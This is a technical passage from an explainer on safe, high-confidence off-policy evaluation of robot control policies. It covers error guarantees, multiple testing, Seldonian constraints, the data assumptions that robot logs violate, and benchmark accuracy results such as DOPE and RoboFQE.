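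The procedure never approved a policy below the floor in the gridworld or marketing tests, and it approved one less than 0.6 percent of the time in mountain car. The marketing test had only ten runs, so its result is compatible with an error rate as high as 26 percent. These tasks have policies far above the floor. A bound on such a policy can be too high without causing a wrong approval, so the low error rates are weak evidence about candidates just below the floor.

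### What δ does not promise

A safe algorithm has at most a 5 percent chance of returning a policy below the floor. It does not follow that a policy it has returned is above the floor with 95 percent confidence. Thomas gives the example of an algorithm that ignores the data, returns "no solution found" 95 percent of the time, and otherwise returns some policy. If the floor is higher than any policy can reach, every policy the algorithm returns is below it. The algorithm is still safe, because it returns a policy only 5 percent of the time.

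Most of the approved policies can be below the performance floor even when the error rate never exceeds δ. Suppose a company runs the procedure on 1,000 tasks, with one candidate policy for each. In 900 tasks the candidate is below the floor, and 5 percent of these candidates, or 45, pass. In the other 100 the candidate is good, but only 30 pass because the logs are small. Of the 75 approved policies, 60 percent are therefore below the floor. This fraction depends on how many candidates are good and how often good ones pass, as well as on the error rate.

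### Why testing many candidates breaks the guarantee

Thomas first considered a simpler approach that found the policy with the highest lower bound, computed from the whole log, and returned it if that bound reached the floor. This approach had far too high an error rate in preliminary experiments.

Suppose two candidates are both below the floor, and each passes by mistake with probability δ. The probability that at least one passes is

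δ + δ − Pr(both pass) ≤ 2δ.

With two candidate policies, the probability of at least one mistake equals 2δ if each mistake has probability δ and the two never happen on the same log. For k candidates, the probability is at most kδ, so with δ = 0.05 the limit is 10 percent for two candidates and 100 percent for twenty. If the mistakes were independent, the probability for twenty would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

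If twenty candidate policies are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is on average 1.87 standard errors too high. An approximate 95 percent lower bound subtracts only 1.64 standard errors, so the bound for the policy with the highest estimate is on average above its true performance.

There are several remedies, which solve somewhat different problems.

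| Remedy | What it allows | Data needed for the same margin, exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test set | A search over any number of policies | 1.25 times as much |
| Error probability δ/k for each candidate | A free choice among k policies listed in advance | 1.8 times as much for k = 20 |
| Joint resampling of all candidates | The same, with an approximate guarantee | Not applicable |
| Bound valid at every stopping time | Repeated tests of one fixed policy | Depends on the method |

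A separate test set uses a fixed share of the log. If the engineer instead tests each of k candidates at δ/k, the data needed grows slowly with k, because both terms of the capped bound's margin depend on ln(2k/δ). A million candidates would need only 4.7 times as much data as one. However, a controller with continuous parameters has infinitely many possible settings, so she must first write down a finite list. She can then test every candidate on the whole log, without risking a poor choice based on 400 episodes.

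Thomas left the δ/k approach as an open question in his thesis. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, applies it to a short list of policies. The bounds all hold at once with probability about 1 − δ, so the algorithm can choose any policy that passes, by any criterion.

Splitting δ is stricter than necessary when the candidates are similar. Twenty nearly identical controllers would pass by mistake on nearly the same logs, so their combined error rate would be close to 5 percent without any correction. Joint resampling accounts for this overlap by resampling the log many times, recording the largest standardized error among all the candidates each time, and replacing the usual critical value of 1.64 with the 95th percentile of those errors. The result is approximate, like any bootstrap bound.

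The betting bounds described earlier allow repeated tests of the same controller. But if that controller fails and a team switches to another, the new one needs its own share of δ.

### Repeated deployments

Each deployment produces new data, which the engineer can use to look for the next improvement. Thomas and colleagues call the repeated procedure Daedalus. It collects a batch of trajectories with the best policy approved so far, adds one-fifth of them to the search set and the rest to the test set, and tests a new candidate. It empties the test set after each approval.

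New trajectories come from better policies, so they are more informative about policies that are better still. After 200 mountain-car trajectories, the repeated procedure with approximate bounds reached a score of 0.7 to 0.86, while a single improvement from a log of the same size reached about 0.6.

The error probability is at most δ in each round but can reach kδ over k rounds. (The 2015 paper prints 2δ, which the thesis corrects.) Every test counts toward k, including those the candidate fails. Someone who tests a new controller each week with δ = 0.05 could approve up to 2.6 bad ones a year on average.

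The engineer can keep the total error probability within δ over any number of rounds by allowing δ/(k(k + 1)) in round k, because these terms add up to δ. The tenth test then uses δ/110 and, with an exact bound, needs about 2.3 times as much data as a test at δ.

The reported experiments used a variant that never empties the test set. Its tests become stronger as data accumulates, but they are no longer independent of the candidates. Each test result determines which policy collects the next batch, that batch influences the next candidate, and the procedure tests this candidate partly on the old trajectories. Thomas and colleagues argue that this influence is small and that the exact bound is conservative enough to offset it. That is plausible, but their proof covers the variant only until the policy first changes.

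If the floor is always the current controller's performance, one wrong approval lowers the standard for the next candidate, and a series of small losses can go unnoticed. Keeping the floor at the original controller's performance prevents a wrong approval from weakening later tests.

### Tracking a bound while a policy learns

In *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022) repeatedly test a policy while it is still learning from recorded data. In each round, they request new trajectories from the existing controller, train the policy on some of them, and use the rest to compute a bootstrap lower bound on its performance. They deploy the policy when this bound exceeds the existing controller's estimated performance.

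An experiment tested this in mountain car for up to ten rounds. Each round used 20 trajectories for training and 280 for testing, all from a partly trained controller that acted at random 30 percent of the time. Of the three learning methods used, behavior cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, could at best match the existing controller, while Double DQN and batch-constrained Q-learning surpassed it.

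The bound from weighted importance sampling never detected these improvements because the learned policies had moved too far from the recorded behavior. Bounds from a learned dynamics model and from the weighted doubly robust estimator did detect them, in the fourth round for Double DQN. The results are averages over 40 runs.

Using new test data in each round avoids testing a policy on trajectories that influenced it. Radi and colleagues say it also avoids the multiple comparisons problem, but the loop stops at the first pass, so a bad policy has up to ten chances to pass. If a policy stayed just below the floor and each test had a 5 percent error rate, the probability of a wrong deployment within ten rounds would be 40 percent. An error rate of 0.5 percent per round would limit that probability to 5 percent but would require about 2.5 times as much test data, by the normal approximation.

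The experiment also doesn't fully support their conclusion that model-based and doubly robust bounds are safe enough. Mountain car is deterministic and easy to model, and they report average bounds, not how often the loop deployed a policy worse than the existing one.

### Several constraints at once

A floor on average return is only one possible requirement. Thomas and colleagues generalized the approach in 2019 to any number of requirements that a user can define. For each requirement i, the user supplies a measure gᵢ, which is above zero if a solution behaves unacceptably, and an error probability δᵢ. An algorithm a is Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction, if for every i

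Pr( gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δᵢ.

Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms correspond to safe and semi-safe ones, but they include algorithms for regression and classification as well.

For the arm, the engineer could require a success rate of at least 0.80 with δ₁ = 0.05 and a collision rate of at most 0.1 percent with δ₂ = 0.01. She only needs to know how to recognize a collision in a recording, not which controllers cause collisions. She could also limit the variability of the return by using the variance bounds by Chandak, Shankar and Thomas, which UMass Amherst's *AI Safety Research* page lists as related work.

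Testing several constraints doesn't raise the error probability the way testing several candidates does. A candidate must pass every test, so one that violates a requirement is returned only if it passes the test for that requirement by mistake. With a separate test set, the probability of returning a controller that violates either of the arm's requirements is therefore at most 5 percent, not 6. To report that both bounds hold simultaneously, the engineer still has to divide δ between them. Adding constraints also makes good controllers fail more often. If a good controller passes each of three independent tests 80 percent of the time, it passes all three only 51 percent of the time.

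The 2019 paper demonstrates the idea on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. Each episode is one day, and the policy calculates how much insulin to inject before meals. A new policy must not increase the prevalence of low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that violated this constraint, even though its reward penalized low blood sugar. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a policy in 200 trials, and it found improvements after one to five months of data.

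That is only about 30 to 150 episodes, but the method randomizes the policy's parameters once per episode, which avoids the long products of weights that would come from randomizing an arm's joint commands. The framework also can't protect against harm that the user did not define.

### Choosing the floor and δ

The floor is usually the old controller's performance, which the engineer can only estimate. An observed success rate of 0.80 over 2,000 episodes has a standard error of about 0.009. If the old controller's true rate is 0.81, a new controller with a true rate of 0.805 would meet a floor of 0.80 but perform worse than the old one. The 2019 algorithm avoids this by comparing a lower bound on the new policy's performance with an upper bound on the old policy's. If each bound used half of δ, the arm's floor would rise to about 0.818.

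An approximate method can also bound the average of (w − 1)G, which directly estimates the improvement over the old controller. When the two controllers are similar, (w − 1)G varies much less than wG.

Setting the floor below the old controller's performance can make sense if the new controller has other advantages, such as speed. Lowering the floor from 0.80 to 0.78 roughly halves the data needed to approve a controller with a true rate of 0.85, because the gap between the true rate and the floor grows from 0.05 to 0.07.

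With exact bounds, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 takes only about twice as much data, compared with 3.5 times as much for a t-test. The right value depends on how much harm a wrong approval would do and how quickly the engineer would notice it. As with the cap, she has to choose both numbers before computing any bounds.

### When the test rejects a good policy

Suppose the new controller's true success rate is 0.85, its weighted returns have a standard deviation of 1, and no weight exceeds 5. With 1,600 test episodes and a floor of 0.80, a t-test approves the controller about 64 percent of the time, and the capped bound approves it about 4 percent of the time. Each rejection means 50 fewer correctly placed parts per 1,000 until the engineer has enough data to try again. This loss is easier to overlook than the faults of a bad controller that is running, because nobody sees what a rejected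 controller would have achieved.

Critics can reasonably object that a new policy will almost always fail such a test when data is scarce, which is when people most need help with the decision. Thomas and colleagues reply that a lack of data doesn't justify using methods without guarantees, and they recommend trying approximate bounds first. They also mention a weaker standard, under which an algorithm may return a solution unless the data show with high confidence that it is harmful. Almost any controller would meet this standard when data is scarce, and they consider the guarantee unsatisfying.

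The reply is convincing when a decent controller is already running, because the engineer can keep it and collect more data. She can use the prediction formula from the search to estimate how much she needs. In the example, the new controller would pass under the capped bound about half of the time with 4,500 test episodes. The reply is weaker when she has no controller to fall back on, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not suit problems that require some decision other than "no solution found".

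Long tasks also remain difficult. Thomas says that problems with long trajectories and very different policies are still out of reach. For the seven-joint arm over 100 steps, the weighted returns have a standard deviation of about 30 instead of 1, so the same test would need roughly 900 times as much data.

### If the environment changes after deployment

If the environment changes, the approval no longer holds. Returning to the old controller isn't necessarily safe either, because the change affects it too. The engineer can allow for a change only if she knows a limit on its effect, as with the bands for the whole distribution of returns.

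Repeated improvement can make such changes harder to handle. Thomas points out that the procedure may converge to a nearly deterministic policy. If the dynamics then change and a different policy becomes better, data from the nearly deterministic one will contain little information about the alternatives. He therefore suggests keeping some randomness in the policy, which slightly lowers performance now but keeps later logs useful.

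## Which assumptions robot data violate

So far the engineer's log has come from a controller with known random commands and has recorded whether each part landed in its slot. Real robot logs rarely look like this. *RoboFQE* tested block stacking on a real robot, using 150 demonstrations by people steering the arm remotely and 100 episodes from an earlier learned controller. Episodes averaged about 500 steps, observations came from two cameras, and a vision-language model labeled which attempts had succeeded. A log like this violates several assumptions at once, and each violation affects some methods more than others.

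### Few episodes and long tasks

Even if the new controller behaved exactly like the old one, so that no reweighting was needed, 250 episodes with an 80 percent success rate would give a 95 percent lower bound on success of only about 0.76 with Student's t and 0.72 with Hoeffding's inequality.

Importance weighting quickly makes this worse. The log would keep half its effective sample size over 500 steps only if the two policies' average commands to the seven-joint arm differed by no more than 0.014 standard deviations per joint, or about a seventieth of a degree. The exact bound remains valid for larger differences, but it soon falls close to zero.

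If both controllers only choose a new target position every 50 steps, and the same low-level software moves the arm there, an episode has ten decisions instead of 500, so the product has ten ratios instead of 500. Otherwise the engineer has to use Q-functions or state-distribution ratios, and her guarantee then depends on the function class used to estimate them.

### Deterministic controllers

Many robot controllers always give the same command for the same observation. If the old controller drew its commands from a continuous distribution, the probability that it gave exactly the new controller's command is zero. As *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) points out, every logged action then gets a weight of zero. Ordinary importance sampling returns zero, which is a valid but useless lower bound, and weighted importance sampling divides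 zero by zero.

The usual repair is kernel smoothing, which gives a logged action more credit the closer it is to the new controller's command τ(o). For one decision, the weight becomes

K_h(a − τ(o)) / b(a|o),

where K_h is a bell-shaped curve of width h and area 1. This is the ordinary importance weight of a controller that adds random noise of width h to its commands.

Choosing h is difficult. A narrow curve stays close to the real controller, but few logged actions then contribute much to the estimate. For a single step of the seven-joint arm, the expected squared weight is about 18 if the added noise is half as large as the old controller's, and about 900,000 if it is a tenth as large. With a wide curve, the estimate is for a controller that nobody plans to run. The resulting bias grows with h² and depends on the curvature of the expected return around the chosen command, which the engineer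 doesn't know.

Kallus and Uehara (2020) show in *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Value and Gradient Estimation for Deterministic Policies* how much smoothing slows convergence when actions are one-dimensional. With the best bandwidth h, the mean squared error for a single decision shrinks like n^(−4/5) instead of 1/n. If the estimator smooths and multiplies over H steps, the rate falls to n^(−4/(H+4)), so halving the mean squared error for a 500-step task would take 2¹²⁶ times as much data. Their estimators based on state-distribution ratios keep the n^(−4/5) rate for any horizon, so halving the error takes 2.4 times as much data. For seven joints, the rate is n^(−4/11) by the standard kernel argument, and halving the error takes 6.7 times as much data.

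In *Kernel Metric Learning for In-Sample Off-Policy Evaluation of Deterministic RL Policies*, Lee, Guntara and colleagues (2024) learn the kernel's distance measure instead of using the same width in every direction. They choose the measure to minimize the error in the updates of a Q-function. This makes the estimate more accurate but doesn't provide a bound.

The engineer can keep an exact bound by deploying the noisy controller itself, because the weights are then correct. The only drawback is that the noise reduces performance. FQE works without noise, but it has to generalize from other commands in the log.

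### Diffusion and flow policies

Diffusion and flow policies have random commands whose probabilities are hard to compute. They start from random noise and turn it into a command over several internal steps, each using a neural network. For a flow policy, one step is

x_{k+1} = x_k + v(x_k, t_k | o) Δt,

where v is a velocity that the network has learned. To find the probability density of a logged command, a program must run these steps backward to the original noise and calculate how much they stretched or compressed the space around it. The backward run is difficult because computing v requires x_k, the value the program is trying to recover. The stretching depends on a matrix of the network's derivatives, which is expensive to compute. *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) describes exact likelihoods for diffusion models as intractable.

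One shortcut replaces the log-probability with a lower limit that is easier to compute. *GenPO++* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resulting ratio is generally wrong, because the gap between the limit and the true log-probability can differ between the two policies. If the new policy's gap is 0.01 smaller than the old policy's at every step, the weight after 500 steps is e⁵, or about 148, times its true value. A lower bound on the new policy's performance computed from such weights could be far too high.

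Two other repairs give exact ratios. The first adds a known amount of random noise at each internal step, so that every step has a simple density. The log must then include the intermediate values, and with ten internal steps, a 500-step episode has 5,000 ratios to multiply. The second repair, by Hu and colleagues, changes the formula for the steps:

x_{k+1} = (1 − σ) x_k + σ x_{k−1} + (1 + σ) Δt v(x_k, t_k | o).

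Given x_{k+1} and x_k, a program can compute v and solve for x_{k−1} directly. The stretching depends only on the fixed number σ, so it cancels when both policies use the same σ and number of steps. The ratio then depends only on the probabilities of the two policies' starting values.

This ratio covers the last two internal values, so the log has to contain both. The estimate is still unbiased because the robot responds only to the command, but the extra value can increase the variance. Hu and colleagues designed the method for training. To use it for evaluation, an engineer would need both controllers in this form before recording begins. The engineer can't recover the probabilities from an old log that lacks the internal values.

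In *STITCH-OPE*, Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues (2025) replace probabilities with the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability. They train a diffusion model on short pieces of logged trajectories and steer it toward the new policy by adding that policy's score and subtracting the old policy's. In theory both scores should count in full, but this can produce physically impossible trajectories, so they usually give the old policy's score less weight. They then join the generated pieces into full episodes and average the predicted rewards, which gives a model-based estimate without a stated error probability.

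### Policies that choose several actions at once

Some robot policies choose a whole chunk of actions from one observation and carry it out without looking again. If the old controller reacted at every step, the correct weight for a chunk of h actions is

π(a₁, …, a_h | o₁) / [b(a₁|o₁) × … × b(a_h|o_h)].

The dynamics still cancel, so the exact bound survives.

If the engineer treats the chunk as one action and learns its value from the log, the learned value is wrong. Suppose a part slips left or right with equal probability after the arm lifts it. The old controller detects the slip, corrects in the right direction and always succeeds. In the log, the chunk "lift, then correct left" succeeds every time, but a policy that commits to it in advance would succeed only half the time. The formula above gives the correct 0.5, because the old controller always corrects left after a left slip and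 never after a right one.

*Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) describes the learned chunk value as unbiased. Li, Park and Levine (2025) explain in *Decoupled Q-Chunking* that this holds only if the logged actions don't depend on what happened during the chunk. They measure violations of this condition by ε, the largest difference in probability between the states in the log and those the robot would reach by replaying the same actions without reacting to what happens. With γ = 0.99, chunks of ten actions and ε = 0.01, the estimated value of a policy that imitates the logged chunks can be off by up to 9.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, and they prove that an error this large can occur.

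### Unknown behavior probabilities

Logs of remotely controlled robots don't include action probabilities, and logs that combine episodes from operators, scripts and older policies often don't record which source produced each episode. Engineers can estimate the missing probabilities by fitting a policy to the logged actions.

Weighting episodes with action probabilities estimated from the log can improve an estimate even when the true probabilities are available. Suppose the old controller grips firmly 50 percent of the time, firm grips succeed 80 percent of the time, and loose grips succeed 40 percent of the time. By chance, 60 of 100 logged episodes have a firm grip. The new controller will grip firmly 80 percent of the time, so its true success rate is 72 percent. If the logged success rates for each grip match the true ones, weighting with the true probability of 50 percent gives an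 estimate of 83 percent, because the log has too many firm grips. Weighting with the observed frequency of 60 percent corrects for this and gives exactly 72 percent.

*Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018) shows that the correction often reduces mean squared error if the fit and the estimate use the same data. It proves that the estimate is biased but converges to the correct value if the fitted class contains the true behavior policy. In that case, the variance for large logs is no higher than with the true probabilities, but the paper does not establish whether this holds for small logs.

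The bias is a serious problem for an exact bound because small errors accumulate over the episode. Suppose the new controller is identical to the old one and the engineer gets everything right except the standard deviation of the old controller's noise. Over 500 steps of the seven-joint arm, a 1 percent error in that estimate raises the expected weight from 1 to about 2, and a 5 percent error raises it to at least four million. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) proves that the bias can grow exponentially with the horizon in the worst case.

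Pooling episodes from several sources causes another error. Suppose half the episodes come from a script that always moves left and half from one that always moves right. A policy fitted to all of them gives each direction a probability of 0.5. Ten left moves in a row then seem to have a probability of 1/1,024, but the true probability is 1/2. Labeling each episode's source solves the problem. So does fitting a policy that takes earlier actions into account, an approach Hanna and colleagues also study. *Infinite-horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies* (2019) uses a policy estimated from several sources in a minimax problem, which avoids multiplying weights over whole episodes.

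### Camera images that don't show the full state

Partial observability affects importance sampling much less than it affects value functions. Suppose a camera can't distinguish a firm grip on a part from a loose one. Firm grips succeed 90 percent of the time and loose ones 50 percent, and the old controller uses each grip half the time.

FQE learns a value of 0.7 for the image of a held part, which is the average success rate in the log. Both grips lead to this image, so FQE gives them the same value and predicts a success rate of 0.7 for every new controller. A controller that grips firmly 80 percent of the time would succeed 82 percent of the time, and one that always grips loosely would succeed 50 percent of the time. Importance sampling gives the correct values in both cases because it connects each grip to the outcome of the same episode.

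Giving the Q-function enough history, such as the last few images, force readings or commands, fixes this problem. In this example, a record of the grip is enough. But each added input makes similar situations rarer in the log, so the regression has to generalize further. *RoboFQE* uses the same inputs as the policy under evaluation and acknowledges that these may omit information needed to predict the return.

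A world model that generates video but not joint positions can't evaluate a policy that also reads joint sensors.

### When the operator saw more than the log

Importance sampling also fails under hidden confounding, which occurs when the old policy used information that affects the outcome but is missing from the log. This is likely when a person controls the robot while standing beside it and the log contains only the robot's camera footage, because the person can see things the cameras miss.

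Suppose half the parts are oily, which the operator can see but the cameras don't record. She carries 80 percent of dry parts fast and 20 percent of oily ones. Fast carries succeed 95 percent of the time with dry parts and 35 percent with oily ones. In the log, half of all carries are fast and 83 percent of those succeed, so every method that uses only the recorded data predicts that a controller that always carries fast will succeed 83 percent of the time. The true rate is 65 percent, and more data won't correct the error.

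Sensitivity analysis requires the user to assume a limit Γ on the factor by which the hidden information could change the operator's odds of choosing an action. Here the overall odds of a fast carry are 1 to 1, but they are 4 to 1 for dry parts and 1 to 4 for oily ones, so the correct limit is Γ = 4. For a given Γ, each fast carry's true weight lies between 1 + 1/Γ and 1 + Γ, and the weights average 2. The worst case gives the failures the largest weight.

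| Assumed limit Γ | Lowest possible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden information) | 0.83 |
| 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.58 |

These values ignore sampling error. With Γ = 2, the bound is still above the true rate of 0.65, so the method is reliable only if the assumed limit is right. The engineer can at least report that the controller would no longer meet a floor of 0.80 if hidden information changed the operator's odds by more than 35 percent.

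Longer tasks are harder because the uncertainty can multiply at each decision. Even with Γ = 1.35, ten such decisions could make an episode's true weight five times its estimate. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) keeps the bounds useful by assuming that hidden information affects only one decision. That assumption may be reasonable for the simulated medical treatments on which the method was tested, but an operator watching a robot could use what she sees at every step.

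Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, allow confounding throughout a task that never ends. They search for the lowest and highest values over all the state-distribution ratios that fit the log and the assumed limit on confounding. These bounds converge to the tightest possible ones as the log grows, but the optimization is hard, so they approximate it. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) reports that existing methods give extremely conservative bounds when hidden factors persist, like the oil on a part.

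### Episodes without success labels

Robot logs often contain images and commands but no rewards, so a success detector has to classify the final image as success or failure. In *RoboFQE*'s real-robot test, the detector agreed with human labels 83.3 percent of the time without training on the task. A version trained on demonstrations from a simulated benchmark was 97.4 percent accurate on that benchmark.

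A missed success only lowers the bound, but a false success can make it too high. Let F be the fraction of the new controller's episodes that fail but receive a success label, and let L be a lower bound on its labeled success rate. Then

J(π) ≥ L − F.

Suppose the engineer computes a lower bound of L = 0.90 with an error probability of 0.025. She then checks 250 randomly chosen episodes by hand and finds 42 wrong labels, an accuracy of about 83 percent. If she knows only the number of wrong labels, all of them could be false successes, so she subtracts the exact binomial upper limit on the label error rate. That limit is 0.22, also with an error probability of 0.025. The corrected bound is 0.90 − 0.22 = 0.68, with a total error probability of 0.05. With six wrong labels instead of 42, the correction would be about 0.05 and the bound 0.85.

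This calculation assumes that the detector is wrong no more often on the new controller's episodes than on the ones she checked. But the new controller may fail in unfamiliar ways, such as leaving a block beside the stack where it looks on top from the camera's angle. Without that assumption, she has to treat false successes as the outcome to be evaluated and compute a weighted upper bound on F, which usually takes far more data. For a log of 250 episodes, she would do better to watch all the videos, which might take four hours at a minute each.

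People who collect demonstrations often delete failed attempts. If success is scored as 1, every remaining episode then has a return of 1. Weighted importance sampling always gives an estimate of 1 on such data, and fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) overestimates because its targets include only states that led to success. Reweighting cannot fix this because the log doesn't record how often the old policy failed.

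### Rewards inferred from people

Sometimes nobody has specified a reward, and the engineer must infer it from demonstrations or from people's preferences between recordings. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) provides a bound for rewards inferred from demonstrations. The method uses a prior over reward functions and a model of how a demonstrator chooses actions to sample many reward functions that are plausible given the demonstrations. For each one, it computes how far the new policy's return falls short of the best possible. The upper bound on the shortfall is a high percentile of these values, with a margin for the limited number of samples.

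Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, apply the idea to Atari games. Their reward is a weighted sum of learned features, so a policy's return under any sampled reward is the sum of its average feature values with the same weights. This lets them compare many rewards without retraining.

In the earlier fixture example, the new controller's success rate is 0.10 higher than the old one's, but its collision rate is also 0.0196 higher. If a collision is as bad as c missed parts, the new controller's advantage is 0.10 − 0.0196c. If people's preferences leave c uncertain, with a 95th percentile of 20, the 95 percent lower bound on the advantage is −0.29, even when the engineer knows both controllers' placement and collision rates exactly.

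Unlike δ, the probability here depends on a prior over rewards and a model of human choice. The method also needs the new policy's average feature values. If these are estimated from another policy's log, they need their own confidence bounds, and every problem in this section applies to them.

### Wear, recalibration and new surroundings

A robot changes while its log is being collected. Suppose wear lowers an arm's success rate steadily from 0.85 to 0.75 over 2,000 episodes. A bound computed from the whole log applies to the average rate, about 0.80, but the arm's current rate is 0.75.

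The engineer can use only recent episodes, but a smaller sample widens the margin. With weights near 1, the average over the last n episodes is too high by about 0.000025n, and a 95 percent normal margin is about 0.66/√n. Their sum reaches its minimum of 0.042 at about 560 episodes, compared with 0.065 for the full log. She needs the rate of wear for this calculation and would normally have to assume it.

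Recalibration abruptly changes where a given command moves the arm, for example when a technician corrects a joint offset of half a degree. The action probabilities, and therefore the weights, stay the same, so nothing in the calculation shows that the older outcomes no longer apply. A new camera position or a different type of part can have a similar effect. The starting positions may also differ, since the block-stacking demonstrations used only five settings per task.

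As with the bands for the whole distribution of returns, the engineer can still get an exact bound if she knows a limit on the change. If the change shifts the probability of any set of episodes by at most η, she can subtract η from the lower bound. But small changes add up, so a shift of 0.0001 per step could lower performance by 0.05 over 500 steps. Running the old controller again can reveal some changes, but not those that affect only the new controller's motions.

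Episodes from the same day also share lighting, calibration and often an operator, so they aren't fully independent. Suppose the 250 episodes come from ten sessions of 25, and outcomes within a session have a correlation of 0.05. The variance of the average is then 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2 times as large as it would be for independent episodes, so the 250 episodes are about as informative as 114 independent ones. If the sessions are independent of each other, the engineer can treat each one as a single data point, but this leaves her with n = 10.

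### Where an exact bound survives

| Assumption | Typical violation | Methods affected | Does an exact bound survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough episodes for the horizon | 250 episodes of 500 steps | Mainly importance sampling and doubly robust estimates | Yes, but it is often close to zero |
| The log contains the new policy's actions | Deterministic controller | Methods that use action ratios | Yes, but it is useful only if the controller runs with added noise |
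| The new policy's action probabilities are computable | Diffusion or flow policy | Methods that use action ratios | Yes, with exact ratios and a log of the internal values; no, with approximate ratios |
| The policy reacts at every step | Chunks of actions | Q-functions for whole chunks | Yes, with importance weights that use the old policy's probability at each step |
| The old policy's action probabilities are known | Remote control, mixed sources | Methods that use action ratios | No, if the probabilities are estimates without a proven error limit |
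| The inputs contain the full state | Camera images | FQE, state-distribution ratios, learned models | Yes, with importance sampling, if the log contains both policies' inputs |
| The log contains everything the old policy used | Operator watching the robot directly | All | Only with a correct limit on the hidden influence and an allowance for sampling error |
| Rewards are in the log | No success labels | All | Yes, with a valid upper bound on false successes under the new policy |
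| The log includes failures | Deleted failed attempts | All | No |
| The reward function is known | Reward inferred from people | All | No, the result depends on a prior and a model of human choice |
| The environment stays the same | Wear, recalibration, new parts | All | Only with a known limit on the change |
| Episodes are independent | Shared sessions and operators | All trajectory-based bounds | Yes, if whole sessions are independent and each counts as one data point |

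## How accurate off-policy evaluation has been on robot tasks

If an assumption is violated, the guarantee no longer holds, but the estimate may still be close to the true return. Researchers check this by computing an estimate from recorded data, running the policy many times and comparing the estimate with the average return. They can test a point estimate (how far it is from the true return), a ranking (whether better policies get higher estimates) or a bound (how often it is wrong over many logs). The main studies on robot tasks test point estimates and rankings, but none measures how often a bound is wrong.

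### Early tests on grasping and simulated control

Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, wanted to choose among controllers that grasp objects using camera images. The controllers were deterministic, which ruled out importance sampling, and models that predict images were not accurate enough. They therefore treated evaluation as a classification problem. An action is feasible if the best possible policy could still succeed after it, and catastrophic otherwise. Every action in a successful episode must have been feasible, but a failed episode doesn't show which action ruined it. Each controller picks the action with the highest value under its own Q-function, and the score of that Q-function is

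score = (share of actions from successful episodes with Q above a threshold) − (share of all logged actions with Q above it).

If 90 percent of the actions from successful episodes have Q-values above the threshold, but only 60 percent of all actions do, the score is 0.30. If the log contains no failures, every Q-function scores zero.

Irpan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the success rate,

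J(π) ≥ 1 − T(ε + c),

where ε is the average probability per step that the policy takes its first catastrophic action, and c is the largest probability that bad luck ruins a feasible one. With both at 0.01, the bound is 0.6 for 20 steps and below zero for 100. It also isn't usable in practice, because ε refers to states the new policy would reach, while the score uses logged states. They call the assumption that the two are close enough a strong one, and test only whether the score correlates with the true return. This is a test of ranking. The score outperformed the baselines and reliably predicted relative performance, even for controllers that had trained in simulation and then ran on a real robot.

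In 2021, Fu and colleagues published DOPE, a benchmark for deep off-policy evaluation on simulated control tasks. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes its two parts, which reuse existing collections of recorded data and cover both idealized and more practical conditions. DOPE uses three measures:

- Mean absolute error is the average distance between the estimated and true returns. To combine tasks, *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) divides it by the gap between the best and worst policies' true returns.
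- Rank correlation compares the order of the estimates with the true order.
- Regret@1 is the amount by which the policy with the highest estimate falls short of the best policy, as *Variational Latent Branching Model for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) explains.

Suppose three controllers have true success rates of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and their estimated rates are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50. The rank correlation is 1 and the regret is zero, but every estimate is 0.20 too high. An engineer who requires a success rate of at least 0.80 would approve the first two controllers based on these estimates, although neither meets the requirement.

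In DOPE, methods based on value functions, such as FQE, were among the most accurate. But the comparison put importance sampling and doubly robust estimates at a disadvantage. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* notes that DOPE estimated the behavior policy's action probabilities from the log, and that both methods are more accurate with the true probabilities. Later work has mostly used the same kinds of measures as DOPE. Goli and colleagues, for instance, compared ten policies per simulated task by squared error, rank correlation and regret.

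### FQE with camera images

In October 2026, *RoboFQE*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, applied FQE to camera-guided arms. A pretrained vision network, DINOv3, turns the images into features, and the Q-function combines these with the action and the written instruction. RoboFQE's only rewards are the labels from its success detector.

The main test used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten manipulation tasks. Each suite's log had 750 trajectories, with 50 human demonstrations and 25 episodes from partly trained policies for each task. Three world models were adapted to the benchmark using the same data. In these models, the policy acts on generated video, and a vision-language model labels the result a success or failure. The table gives the error in the estimated return of one policy per suite, as a percentage of the true return.

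| Suite | Maximum steps | *RoboFQE* | Cosmos 2.5-AC | Ctrl-World | WorldGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 220 | 3.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% | 24.2% |
| Object | 280 | 4.6% | 7.6% | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| Goal | 300 | 2.3% | 8.0% | 8.7% | 50.0% |
| Long | 520 | 5.6% | 54.4% | 58.8% | 69.2% |

This tests point estimates. The gap on the longest suite is large, probably because a world model generates each piece of video from its own earlier output, so its errors accumulate, while FQE never generates a trajectory.

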